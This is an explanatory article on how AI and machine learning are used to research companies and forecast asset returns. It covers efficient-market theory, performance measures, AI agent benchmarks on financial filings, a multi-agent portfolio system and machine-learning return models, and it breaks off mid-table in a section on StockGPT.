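# Using AI to research investments and forecast markets and the economy

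## What it means to predict a market, and how predictions are scored

Investors and economists use artificial intelligence to read company documents, estimate economic indicators, forecast the returns on stocks and other assets, and choose trades. Quantitative hedge funds were fitting statistical models to price data decades before today's chatbots, but software can now also find and read the annual reports, news stories and conference calls that human analysts use. Investors want to know whether the forecasts work on outcomes the model could not have known, after accounting for market exposure, luck and costs. This is hard to establish, largely because "predict" can mean different things.

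In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to examples instead of following one written by hand. Given thirty years of company accounts and the returns that followed, for example, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output closely matches that history. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a machine-learning model that people use to read, reason and write. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and its training cutoff is the date when that text ends. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to do things such as search the web, query data or place trades.

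Most claims about AI in investing rest on a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have traded in the past. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019) warn in *Estimation Error and the "Fundamental Law of Active Management"* that a backtest shows only what happened over one period of history, and that investors have lost wealth and careers by assuming it showed more than that.

### Three different jobs

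"Predicting the market" can mean at least three things. One is estimating an economic quantity, such as this month's inflation or the revenue a retailer will report on Thursday. Another is giving the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance that the central bank cuts interest rates in December. A third is forecasting a price change that other investors have not already priced in, which an investor needs to do to beat an index fund.

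Each of these jobs is scored differently. Someone who estimates inflation can compare the estimate with the official figure and with what professional economists expected. Someone who gives probabilities can check whether, over many forecasts, the events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Someone who forecasts a price change has to be more accurate than the current price, which already reflects the guesses of everyone who has traded on it.

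Suppose analysts' published forecasts put the retailer's quarterly revenue at $100 million, and an AI system correctly estimates $110 million. The shares may well still fall when the retailer reports that figure if the investors who set the price had come to expect $112 million. Similarly, suppose a contract trades at 70 cents and pays $1 if the central bank cuts rates. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a cut at 70% would make no profit on average by trading it.

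Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, had language models read companies' earnings announcements as they came out and predict how the share price would react. The models kept overestimating how excited investors would be by strong results. An automatic procedure then analyzed the errors and rewrote the models' instructions. The central new rule was to assume that good news is already in the price. Under this rule, record profits and 20% growth usually count as neutral, and only a shock such as a doubling of the company's own guidance justifies a confident "up".

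### Why the price is hard to beat

The argument that nobody should expect to beat the price rests on competition. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) gave the standard definition of an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* how competition produces such prices. If a signal shows that a share will be worth more next month than it is today, the traders who see it buy now and push the price up until it reflects the signal. The signal is then useless for forecasting. Only the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk remains predictable, and collecting it takes no forecasting skill.

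Cochrane and Moskowitz admire Fama, but they treat market efficiency as a claim that the data could have refuted. By their account, it has mostly survived. Simple trading rules, such as buying when the market rose yesterday, have done essentially no better than luck once researchers account for the fact that only successful traders leave records. They accept some exceptions, such as when investors find it hard to sell short (bet that a price will fall).

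Taken literally, though, the theory contradicts itself. If prices already contained all information, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would then contain no information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In their model, part of a risky asset's payoff can be learned in advance at a cost c, and the rest cannot be learned in advance at all. Some traders pay to become informed, while the others only watch the price. The price rises when the informed traders have good news, but it also moves with the random supply of the asset, so the uninformed traders cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or low supply. This noise lets the informed traders earn back their costs.

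As more traders pay for the information, two things eat into the reward. The price follows the information more closely, so the uninformed get more of it free, and there are fewer uninformed traders left to profit from. The process stops when paying for research leaves a trader no better off than not paying. At that point, in Grossman and Stiglitz's example, the share of the learnable part's variance that the price fails to reveal is

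(e²ᵃᶜ − 1) ÷ n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. To put numbers on it: if a × c is 0.01 and n is 0.25, the price hides about 8% of what there is to learn. Halve the cost of research and it hides about 4%.

AI that makes research cheaper for everybody should make prices more informative and leave less to find. The traders in the model are all alike, so it doesn't cover an investor who can read documents more cheaply than the rest. That investor is presumably the one who gains, but only while the advantage lasts.

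In the sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) accepted the point about costs. He called the extreme version of efficiency "surely false" and gave a more sensible one, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earned. Forecasters can still profit under that version, though their profit is mostly payment for work that others cannot do as cheaply.

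Acting on a price forecast changes the price, a difficulty that weather forecasters don't face. If a share trades at $100 and a fund has good reason to think it will be worth $103 next week, the fund's own buying may push the price to $102, removing most of the forecast return before the fund has finished buying. *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2002) argues that stable patterns "self-destruct" once many investors find them, so the relationships in past data keep shifting. A model that was right about the 2010s can therefore be wrong about next year even if it contains no mistakes.

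### The measures

Several standard measures are meant to separate skill from other sources of profit, and a recent experiment provides numbers to illustrate them. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had an AI agent search the web each trading day from April 2025 and score every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest US listed companies. They then tracked a portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks.

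The return on an investment is its gain as a fraction of what the investor put in:

return = (end price − start price + dividends) ÷ start price

Chen and Pu's portfolio returned about 50% in nine months, while its benchmark, the Russell 1000, returned about 26%. A benchmark return is what an investor would have earned by holding a stated index or portfolio instead. An investor could have earned more than half of the portfolio's return by holding a Russell 1000 index fund.

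The remaining 24 percentage points might still not be skill. A portfolio's factor exposure is the part of its behaviour that broad forces explain, such as the whole market, company size or recent price momentum. If a portfolio tends to move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and the market beats the risk-free interest rate by 20%, the portfolio should beat it by 30% with no insight at all. Analysts estimate the exposures by fitting this equation to the portfolio's returns:

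return − risk-free rate = alpha + (exposure × factor return, summed over the factors) + noise

Alpha is the average return left after accounting for factor exposures. Chen and Pu report an alpha of 18.4 basis points (0.184 percentage points) a day, using five common factors plus momentum.

A strategy's alpha depends on which risk factors are included, and there is no definitive list. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether prices are right also tests a model of what investors should earn for bearing risk, so an unexplained return means either that prices were wrong or that the model left out a risk. He considered this a more serious obstacle than uncertainty about costs.

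The Sharpe ratio brings in how bumpy the ride was:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility of that excess return

Volatility here means the standard deviation, the usual size of the swings around the average. Analysts usually state the ratio per year. Chen and Pu's portfolio scored 2.43, though nine months is a short period from which to estimate it. Since a fund can earn a high Sharpe ratio just by holding the market during a calm boom, investors also use the information ratio, which, as *The Sharpe Ratio* (2022) explains, puts a benchmark in place of the risk-free rate:

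information ratio = average of (return − benchmark return) ÷ volatility of (return − benchmark return)

Some authors instead define the information ratio as alpha divided by the volatility of the unexplained return. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) describes a long-run information ratio of 0.10 as good and 0.50 as excellent. The average across nearly 1,900 US equity mutual funds was −0.20 in the three years to March 2020.

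Those measures grade a portfolio. Two others grade the forecasts behind it. The information coefficient is simply a correlation:

information coefficient = correlation between forecasts and the returns that followed

The information coefficient is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for useless ones, but even good values are low. *Problems in Measuring the Quality of Investment Information* puts the likely maximum at 0.10 for predictions covering every stock on the New York Stock Exchange. It also warns that a coefficient measured on only 30 of those stocks will vary by plus or minus 0.35 through chance, so a mediocre analyst can look excellent one quarter and terrible the next.

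Out-of-sample R² measures the share of forecast error that a model removes, compared with a simple baseline, on data not used to build it:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the baseline's squared errors)

The baseline might be the average past return. A model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative R², which happens often. When forecasts have the right average and scale, R² is roughly the square of the information coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to an R² of 0.04%. Cochrane and Moskowitz note that even a small R² can mean a large difference in return between the stocks a model ranks highest and lowest.

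The two measures can disagree, as they did in Koijen and Levy's experiment. Rewriting the model's instructions cut its squared error by about 30% in training but hardly raised the share of variation in returns that its predictions explained. The error fell mostly because the predictions were no longer too high overall, which does little for an investor who only needs to know which stocks will do better than others. Koijen and Levy's regressions did explain 11 to 16% of the variation in returns around earnings announcements, far more than any result in the previous paragraph. But predicting the market's reaction to a document the model has already been given is easier than predicting next month's return.

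### Right 51% of the time

A forecaster who calls the direction of a price move correctly 51% of the time has an information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, of 0.02. This assumes that each forecast and outcome is recorded as +1 for up or −1 for down, and that ups and downs are equally common in both. The correlation is then the share of right calls minus the share of wrong ones, 0.51 − 0.49.

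Whether that is worth anything depends on how often the forecaster gets to use it. In the late 1980s Richard Grinold, an investment researcher, derived a rule that the industry calls the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets per year)

With 6,000 independent bets a year, about 24 per trading day, the square root is 77.5 and the information ratio is about 1.55. Counting right and wrong calls gives the same ratio. The forecaster expects 3,060 right calls and 2,940 wrong ones, a surplus of 120, while luck typically shifts the surplus by about 77 either way. Such a forecaster would have a losing year only about 6% of the time, before costs. Mauboussin and Callahan apply the same arithmetic to a casino with a 2.7% edge at roulette, whose information ratio is 0.027 on a single spin and 27 over a million spins. They also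 cite the view of Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician who worked at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies in its early days, that someone who trades a lot can succeed by being right 51% of the time.

The word carrying the weight is "independent". Six thousand bets on technology stocks are to some extent one bet on technology, made 6,000 times. If correlation leaves only 100 effective bets, the information ratio is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, and the forecaster loses money in about 42 years out of 100. It takes very little correlation to do that damage. For equal-sized bets whose profits all have the same correlation with one another,

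effective bets = number of bets ÷ (1 + (number of bets − 1) × correlation)

and a correlation of just 0.01 is enough to turn 6,000 bets into about 100. Adding more bets of the same kind barely helps, because the information ratio can never rise much above 0.2 however many there are. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, describes a similar ceiling in more general models, and says that many practitioners wrongly count every stock they hold as a separate bet and so get information ratios that are too high.

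*How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?* (Polakow and Gebbie, 2018) gives an idea of how wrong that can be. Polakow and Gebbie found at most eight separate directions of movement in about four years of daily returns on 41 of the most heavily traded South African stocks. Adding eight series for government bonds raised the count to nine. South Africa's market is unusually concentrated and their counting method is rough, so the ratio won't carry over exactly to the United States. But the gap between 41 and eight is too big to be an artefact of the method alone.

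Skill also tends to fall as the number of bets grows. *Quant 4.0* (2023), a survey of machine learning in quantitative investing, points out that a strategy can always trade more by accepting weaker signals, but that this lowers its accuracy. Michaud and colleagues go further and reject the comparison with roulette, because a casino has a known, constant, positive edge, while an investor has to estimate an edge from noisy data, and that edge changes over time. In periods when it is negative, making more bets loses money faster.

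The 51% figure is also based on wins and losses of equal size. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that, over 50 bets, an investor who is right 80% of the time but whose wins are only 0.3 times the size of their losses has the same information ratio (0.3) as one who is right 30% of the time and whose wins are 2.6 times the size of their losses. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about a trading system from an advertisement that gives only its accuracy.

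A fund that can spread its bets over thousands of nearly unrelated trades may have a very good business even if its forecasts are wrong 49 times in 100. For a person deciding whether to buy one particular share, a forecast with that error rate is barely distinguishable from no forecast.

### What a reliable forecast has to survive

A reliable forecast has to work on new data, meaning outcomes that nobody used to build or choose the model. With a language model, the outcomes should also fall after its training cutoff, since it may otherwise reproduce them from its training data, an error researchers call look-ahead bias. The forecast also has to beat a fair baseline, such as the consensus of economists for an inflation estimate or an index of similar stocks for a stock portfolio. The gain has to remain after adjusting for factor exposure, and the joint-hypothesis problem is always a reason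 to be cautious about what is left.

A trading strategy also has to cover its costs, which is hard with a small edge. If a typical stock moves 1.5% in a day, a trader who is right 51% of the time earns an average of (51% − 49%) × 1.5%, or 3 basis points, per bet. Trading costs of 3 basis points per bet would cancel that profit.

The result also has to repeat in other periods, and preferably in other markets, because many people are searching for ways to predict markets and the lucky ones are more likely to publish. If a thousand forecasters with no skill each make 6,000 independent coin-flip bets in a year, about 60 of them will finish with an information ratio of 1.55 or better, and about four of those will do so again the next year.

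## Using AI to gather and analyse company information

Investment firms now use AI mostly for research and relatively little for forecasting. The research starts with filings, the reports that listed companies must submit to a regulator, and with transcripts of the calls on which executives answer analysts' questions. A language model can find and read the relevant documents, copy out the figures and compare them with competitors'. It can then build a valuation model, a spreadsheet that estimates what a share is worth from the company's expected profits, and draft a report for a colleague or client. Quantitative teams also use language models to write and test the code for trading signals.

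### Who uses it

The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers around the world in February 2026. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, 27% were running pilots and 18% had done neither. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* lists the most common uses as generating and researching ideas, processing outside data and looking for signals. Far fewer managers used AI to construct portfolios or place trades, and only about 5% let it make decisions even semi-autonomously.

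In the same survey, 69% of managers reported more efficient operations, but only 8% reported measurably better returns. Even the 8% is hard to interpret, because a manager who has a good year after adopting AI can't easily tell whether AI was the reason. In a survey of 125 European managers by EFAMA, the industry's trade body, 64% were running live AI systems but only 21.5% measured the return on their spending (Knab, *EFAMA survey*, 2026).

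AIMA's *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’*, a 2025 survey by the hedge fund trade body, found that 95% of 150 fund managers, with about $788 billion between them, used generative AI. That presumably includes people who use a chatbot for routine office work. When Bloomberg asked 150 quantitative team leaders about investment research, 54% had not adopted generative AI, according to A-Team Insight's *GenAI Yet to Dominate Quant Teams, Bloomberg Survey Finds*. Funds whose whole strategy runs on AI are much rarer, at about 2.7% of the US hedge funds sampled for 2023 in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*.

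Managers also have an incentive to sound modern when they fill in a survey. Morningstar's *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026) instead searched notes written by Morningstar analysts since 2019, covering about 3,200 investment strategies a year. It found meaningful adoption at fewer than 20 firms. That count may be too low, since an analyst assessing a fund might not mention a tool that only speeds up reading.

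Large hedge funds express both enthusiasm and caution about AI. Some teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do their own research, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use*. But Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than to come up with the case for an investment. Greg Bond, the chief investment officer of Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to depend on the software's output.

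### How an agent answers a question from filings

One question in Finance Agent v2, a test from the evaluation company Vals AI, is whether the US health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate for 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. US law requires health insurers to pay rebates when their medical loss ratio, the share of premiums they spend on care, falls below a threshold, usually 80% or 85%. According to *Thomson* (2026), an agent has two hours and six tools: a search of EDGAR (the US regulator's database of filings), a web search, a web page reader, a tool for retrieving information from documents, a calculator and a source of share prices.

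The agent first searches for the annual reports covering 2020 and 2025. Companies publish these reports early in the following year, so an agent that picks the report dated 2020 gets data for fiscal 2019 instead.

The next step is retrieval. An annual report can run to hundreds of pages, so the software usually cuts it into passages and pulls out those that best match the query. Centene calls its version of the medical loss ratio the "health benefits ratio", so a search for "medical loss ratio" may return the legal description of the rebate rule and miss the table with the number. The search may also return a figure that the company has since revised.

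Then the agent extracts the numbers. Income statements show several years side by side, and a figure from the wrong year looks just as plausible as the right one. The words "in millions" often appear only once, above the table. If the software separates them from the figures, the agent can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Calculation is the easiest step to make reliable, because a calculator does the arithmetic. But an agent that divides medical costs by total revenue instead of premiums will get a ratio that is too low and may report a rebate that never existed.

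Finally, the agent cites its sources. It should copy the link it used, because a reference written from memory may point to a document that doesn't exist or doesn't contain the number.

An agent can get all of this right and still draw the wrong conclusion. If both ratios are above the threshold, it might conclude that Centene owed no rebates. But the law applies the rebate rule separately by state and type of policy, so an insurer can be above the threshold overall and still owe rebates in one state.

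### How a 1% error becomes a 39% error

Suppose a company generated $103 million of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) this year and $100 million last year, so that it grew by 3%. A simple valuation formula assumes that this growth continues forever:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 9%, the business is worth $106.1 million ÷ 0.06, or about $1,768 million. Subtracting $768 million of debt leaves about $1,000 million, or $20 for each of the 50 million shares.

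Now suppose the agent takes last year's figure from last year's filing, which put it at $99 million before the company revised it. Growth rises to 4.04% and the value of the business to about $2,161 million. The debt hasn't changed, so each share now appears to be worth about $28. A 1% error in one input has raised the estimated share value by 39%. If the shares trade at $24, the investor buys them, although the correct figures would have shown that they were overpriced.

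Every number in the faulty model comes from a real filing, and the arithmetic is right. The same mistake would do less damage in a careful analyst's model, which wouldn't assume that one year's growth rate will continue forever. But most valuation models subtract debt and depend heavily on growth, and both of these magnify errors.

### Scores on professional tasks

AI systems are now very good at finding a single figure in a document. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models' scores on data extraction tests are mostly too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. The paper's own test, from the company Samaya AI, has 220 questions written by experts and 11,543 separate grading points, about 52 per question. In August 2026 the best systems scored only 33% on finding companies that fit an investor's criteria and 39% on questions about whole industries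 and economies. These questions are probably harder because the system has to search widely, and its answer doesn't show which companies it missed.

Finance Agent v2 tests AI on the work of an entry-level analyst. Each question has one defensible answer, but reaching it can require several filings, unstated industry conventions or a detail buried in a footnote. Three language models grade the answers, and an answer that fails on an essential point can't make up for it elsewhere. Analysing disclosures and building financial models are by far the hardest of the nine categories. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) describes the Vals AI tests as the de facto reference for this kind of work because several leading developers report their results on them.

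Other tests require longer documents. FinDeepResearch, the main test in *FinNextAssist* (2026), requires full reports on 64 companies in eight markets and four languages. It grades them at four levels, from recognising facts through calculation and abstraction to interpretation.

All of these tests measure the quality of research rather than the ability to forecast returns. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) notes that such tests typically check whether answers are correct, whether the reasoning is good or whether the model correctly predicts the direction of earnings. The paper instead compares models' readings of filings with later share returns. An agent could score 100% on reading filings and still be unable to forecast returns if prices already reflect what the filings contain.

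### Report2Alpha-Bench: research scored against the market

A more direct way to connect the two is to have agents do the research and then test their signals on later market data. Zhang, Yang and Meng did this in *Report2Alpha-Bench* (November 2026). They gave four models a broker's research report on Chinese shares and asked each to turn the report's idea into a signal, a program that scores every stock every day. One report, for example, was about how prices behave when trading volume surges.

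In each of seven rounds, every model proposed up to 100 hypotheses, wrote code for them and received backtest results for 2022 and 2023. A fixed rule then picked a pool of signals using only those two years. To qualify, a signal needed a Sharpe ratio of at least 3 and a correlation below 0.6 with every signal already in the pool. The researchers tested the pool on 2024 and 2025, after removing returns from exposure to factors such as company size and momentum. The score was the pool's Sharpe ratio as a percentage of 6, capped at 100, and any ratio below 2 scored zero.

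Each of the four models worked on seven reports, making 28 runs. Nineteen pools passed, and the average score across all 28 was 48.4. When the researchers applied the same rule to first-round signals only, the average was 25.4.

| Model | Score, first round only | Score, all rounds | Reports passed (of 7) | Sharpe ratio of 20 best signals, 2022–23 | Same signals, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
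| gpt-6.1-sol | 31.0 | 74.7 | 7 | 3.93 | 3.24 |
| gpt-6.1-terra | 17.0 | 56.6 | 5 | 3.83 | 2.78 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 28.1 | 35.8 | 4 | 3.73 | 2.29 |
| muse-spark-1.3 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 3 | 3.67 | 2.03 |

The models looked almost equally good in backtests on 2022 and 2023 data, which would have given an investor little basis for choosing between them. On later data, the strongest model's best signals lost 18% of their Sharpe ratio, while the weakest model's lost 45%.

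The better models tried more varied ideas. On a report about candlestick patterns (shapes in price charts), gpt-6.1-sol removed one component of the method at a time, found that some made no difference, and moved on to price data from within the day. Its pool scored 82.1. On the same report, deepseek-v4.1-flash mostly adjusted the settings of the original method, and none of its 123 signals qualified. Across all 28 runs, pools tended to score higher when the ideas within each round were less alike, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score.

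This partly supports a complaint from practitioners. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, says that agents are poor at generating ideas and most useful for exploring experienced researchers' ideas. Every run in the experiment started from a human analyst's idea, but 90 of the 106 signals in the final pools came from later rounds, so the models did more than copy the report.

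The experiment doesn't show that the signals would make money. Zhang, Yang and Meng also simulated portfolios that bought the favoured stocks, which beat an index of the available shares by 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points a year, before trading costs. The portfolios replaced 11 to 19% of their holdings every day, so a cost of 0.1% per trade reduced the advantage to between −0.5 and 1.7 points.

The test also does not meet the condition that the model could not have known the outcome. The agents had no backtest results for 2024 and 2025 while they worked, but their training data may have covered those years and even included later reports on how the same signals had performed. Each model tried each report only once, so a second run could change the ranking.

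### A portfolio built by 44 agents

Before choosing individual shares, a pension fund or endowment decides how to divide its money among broad asset classes, such as US shares, government bonds and gold. In April 2026 Andrew Ang, who ran factor investing at BlackRock for a decade, circulated a paper on automating this decision with roughly 50 AI agents, according to *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*. The September version, *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026), describes 44 agents.

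People write the policy statement that sets the fund's goals and limits, and agents do the rest. One agent classifies the state of the economy, and others estimate the return and volatility of each of 18 asset classes. Then 21 agents each propose a portfolio using a different method. One of them looks for a method the others don't use, and another builds a portfolio as different as possible from the rest. Each agent reviews two of the other proposals, and then they vote. A final agent, acting as chief investment officer, combines the proposals and writes a memo for the board.

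The language models' judgment matters a great deal at some steps. In a run from March 2026, standard methods gave estimates of the future return on US growth shares ranging from 3.2% a year, based on current valuations, to 13.3%, based on history. An automatic blend gave 8.2%, which the agent lowered to 6.2%. Ang and colleagues interpret this as scepticism about expensive shares, since the agents barely reduced their estimates for cheaper ones, but acknowledge that a general bearish bias could also explain it.

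The deliberation seems to have mattered less at other steps. The method ranked first after 42 reviews and a vote received 3.1% of the final weight, while the one ranked 19th received the most, 11.1%. The result was not far from a plain average of the 21 methods, since equal weights would have given each 4.8% and 20 of them received between 2.7% and 6.7%.

The recommended portfolio held 44.9% in shares. Had it kept those weights from 1996 to 2026, its worst fall would have been 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Ang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to holding fewer shares, and present the run "not as evidence of outperformance". A second run could give different numbers, and a clean backtest is impossible because the models' training data already includes that history.

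The paper shows that software can carry out the whole process in minutes, with written reasons at every stage, whereas staff need hours per asset class just to estimate returns. It is not known whether the decisions are any better, and the three authors, who co-founded the company Altbridge, say that only live results can settle the question. They also warn that agents built on the same language model may share its errors, which would turn 21 apparently different opinions into "a single hidden bet".

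### Catching the errors

Software can do the easiest checks. It can confirm that a balance sheet balances, that the parts of a company's revenue add up to its total, that each figure has the right year and unit, and that the cited page contains the number. Ang and colleagues keep all calculations in ordinary code, outside the language model, so that anyone can repeat them.

The results of automatic checks still need to be reviewed. Zhang, Yang and Meng scanned the code of 3,897 signals for data that a trader could not yet have had, and flagged 627. Tracing each one through the code cleared 417. The other 210 all came from a single run, in which muse-spark-1.3 had applied a filter meant for the previous day's data to the current day's, so the signals used closing prices before the market had closed. The error disqualified all ten signals that would have entered the pool, and the run scored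 zero.

Checking by hand takes longer. If a report contains 60 figures and an analyst needs two minutes to compare each with its source, the job takes two hours. Checking ten at random takes 20 minutes, but if three of the 60 are wrong, the analyst has only a 43% chance of finding any of them. It is better to start with the figures that affect the valuation most, such as last year's cash flow in the example above.

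Checking figures against their sources won't catch a wrong inference from correct numbers, like the one about Centene's rebates. Catching it takes someone who knows the business and reads the argument critically, but people tend to stop reading critically when a system is usually right. Ang and colleagues suggest requiring the investment committee to record a response to every departure from policy that the agents flag, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

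## Forecasting returns from prices and accounting data

Investors can use reliable figures to compare companies as well as to value them one at a time. A quantitative fund gathers the same few dozen facts about thousands of companies, works out which kinds of shares went on to do well, and buys the shares that look similar today. Researchers have good data for testing this approach, since records of share prices and company accounts go back decades. Most researchers follow much the same procedure.

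### The standard procedure

The researcher starts with a table that has one row for each company in each month. The columns hold characteristics such as the company's size, its book value relative to its market price, its profitability, how easily its shares trade, and its return over the past month and the past year. The last column holds the return over the following month, which the model has to predict.

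A company may not publish its December accounts until March, so a careful researcher delays their use in the model by several months. The training data also has to include companies that later went bankrupt, because a model trained only on survivors learns that troubled companies recover.

Next, the researcher splits the table by time. The model fits its rule to the earliest years, the training period. The researcher then tries different settings on the following years, the validation period, and keeps those that forecast best. The last years are the test period, which the researcher should use only once. A random split would put shares from the same month in both the training and the test data. If the market crashed that month, the training data would already contain information about how the shares in the test data did.

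Each month in the test period, the researcher ranks all shares by forecast return, then simulates buying the top tenth and selling short the bottom tenth. The portfolio's profit is the difference between the two groups' returns, so a rise or fall in the whole market mostly cancels out.

### Interactions and penalties

A linear regression multiplies each characteristic by a single coefficient and adds up the products. Suppose that small companies whose shares fell 10% last month tend to gain 2% this month, while large companies with the same fall tend to gain nothing. A regression on last month's return has to use one coefficient for both groups. If there are equal numbers of each, it forecasts a 1% gain for every company that fell 10%, which is too low for the small companies and too high for the large ones.

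A decision tree can let the effect of one company characteristic depend on another. For example, it can split companies by size and then split only the small ones by last month's return. A single tree is crude, so researchers combine hundreds. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the data, while a boosted ensemble adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. A neural network takes weighted sums of the characteristics, usually sets negative sums to zero, and feeds the results into further weighted sums, which also lets it model these interactions.

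A researcher could add the size effect to a linear regression by hand, but 94 characteristics form 4,371 pairs, and the researcher would have to know which pairs to add.

The price of flexibility is that the model can also fit noise, and share returns are nearly all noise. If a typical share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 15% and a model achieves an out-of-sample R² of 0.4%, the part it can forecast has a standard deviation of 15% × √0.004, or about 0.95%. The rest is roughly 16 times as large. Researchers therefore add a penalty to the quantity that the model tries to minimize:

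average squared error + λ × total size of the coefficients

A larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero, so a characteristic has to reduce the error noticeably to keep its influence. Ridge regression measures the size of the coefficients by squaring them. The lasso uses their absolute values, which removes many characteristics altogether, and the elastic net combines the two measures. Researchers use the validation period to choose λ. For trees and neural networks, they limit the depth or stop training early.

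Even a forecast this weak can be useful when applied to thousands of shares. If forecasts follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom tenth the same distance below. With a standard deviation of 0.95%, the expected gap between the two groups' returns is about 3.3% a month.

### The founding comparison

Most later work builds on the comparison that Gu, Kelly and Xiu ran in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020). They used nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016 and 94 characteristics of each. They combined these characteristics with eight measures of the state of the economy and added industry labels, which gave more than 900 predictors. They trained the models on the first 18 years, validated them on the next 12 and tested them on the last 30, refitting them every year.

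| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all predictors | −3.46% |
| Elastic net, all predictors | 0.11% |
| Ordinary regression, three predictors (size, value, momentum) | 0.16% |
| Random forest | 0.33% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

The ordinary regression with every predictor did much worse than the baseline of forecasting zero for every stock. Adding the penalty eliminated most of that shortfall. Trees and neural networks roughly doubled the R² of the three-predictor regression, a gain Gu, Kelly and Xiu attribute to interactions between predictors. Using more than three hidden layers didn't help, presumably because there was too little signal to train a deeper network.

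When companies were weighted by market value, the best neural network's long-short portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-predictor regression. Both figures are before trading costs.

The split by time doesn't remove all the hindsight from this result. Researchers know about many of the 94 characteristics because later studies found that they had predicted returns, often in the same years now used as the test period. An investor in 1987 could not have had that list. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) built strategies from a broad set of accounting signals that an investor could have assembled at the time. These strategies still made significant profits, but significantly smaller ones than those in earlier studies.

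### How much depends on shares that are hard to trade

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, in *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, tested Gu, Kelly and Xiu's three-layer network after removing shares that a large investor would struggle to trade. They first dropped microcaps (the smallest listed companies), then companies with no Standard & Poor's credit rating, and then rated companies within a year of a downgrade. The table gives monthly results from 1987 to 2017 for long-short portfolios with the same amount of money in each share. The alphas are adjusted for six common factors.

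| Shares included | Network: return | Network: alpha | Linear regression: return | Linear regression: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% | 1.22% | 1.55% |
| No microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% | 0.47% | 0.51% |
| Rated companies only | 1.37% | 0.65% | 0.44% | 0.56% |
| Rated, no recent or coming downgrade | 0.67% | −0.03% | 0.51% | 0.47% |

Removing microcaps halved the network's return and cut its alpha by 84%. On this measure the network no longer beats linear regression, although the estimates are too imprecise to say which is better. But when more money went into larger companies, linear forecasts earned only 0.08% a month across all shares, while Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023) gives 0.95% to 2.18% a month for the machine-learning methods. Ng, in *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks*, reports that these returns also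 fell, by 62% without microcaps, 68% without unrated companies and 80% without companies near a downgrade.

The last of these restrictions is stricter than anything an investor could apply, because nobody knows in advance which companies will be downgraded over the next year. It still helps show where the profit comes from.

The pattern fits the argument that competition makes prices hard to beat. Where shares are illiquid or hard to borrow, a wrong price can last because exploiting it costs too much, and a model trained on past returns will find it. Even with the restrictions, the signals remained profitable in recent years and for shares that the model bought, according to the published abstract of *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*. The profit on bought shares matters to the many funds that cannot sell short.

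In line with these results, a study summarised by the CFA Institute recommends simple penalised regressions for large, liquid shares and more complex models for small and less efficient parts of the market. But a large fund can invest the least in those parts.

### StockGPT: from 119% a year to 6%

A model with a very different design shows the same dependence. In *StockGPT*, Mai (2024) trained a small model similar to those behind ChatGPT on share returns instead of words. He sorted daily returns into 402 bins, each half a percentage point wide over nearly all of the range, and treated the bins as a vocabulary. Given 256 consecutive daily returns on a share, about a year's worth, the model gives a probability for each bin on the following day. The forecast is the average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities.

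Mai trained the model once, on data up to 2000, and tested it on 2001 to 2023. The training data included nothing from the test period, so the model could not have memorised the answers. He excluded the smallest tenth of companies and, on each day of the test, bought the tenth of the remaining stocks with the highest forecast returns and sold the tenth with the lowest.

| | Traded at once | Traded one day later |
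|---|---|---|
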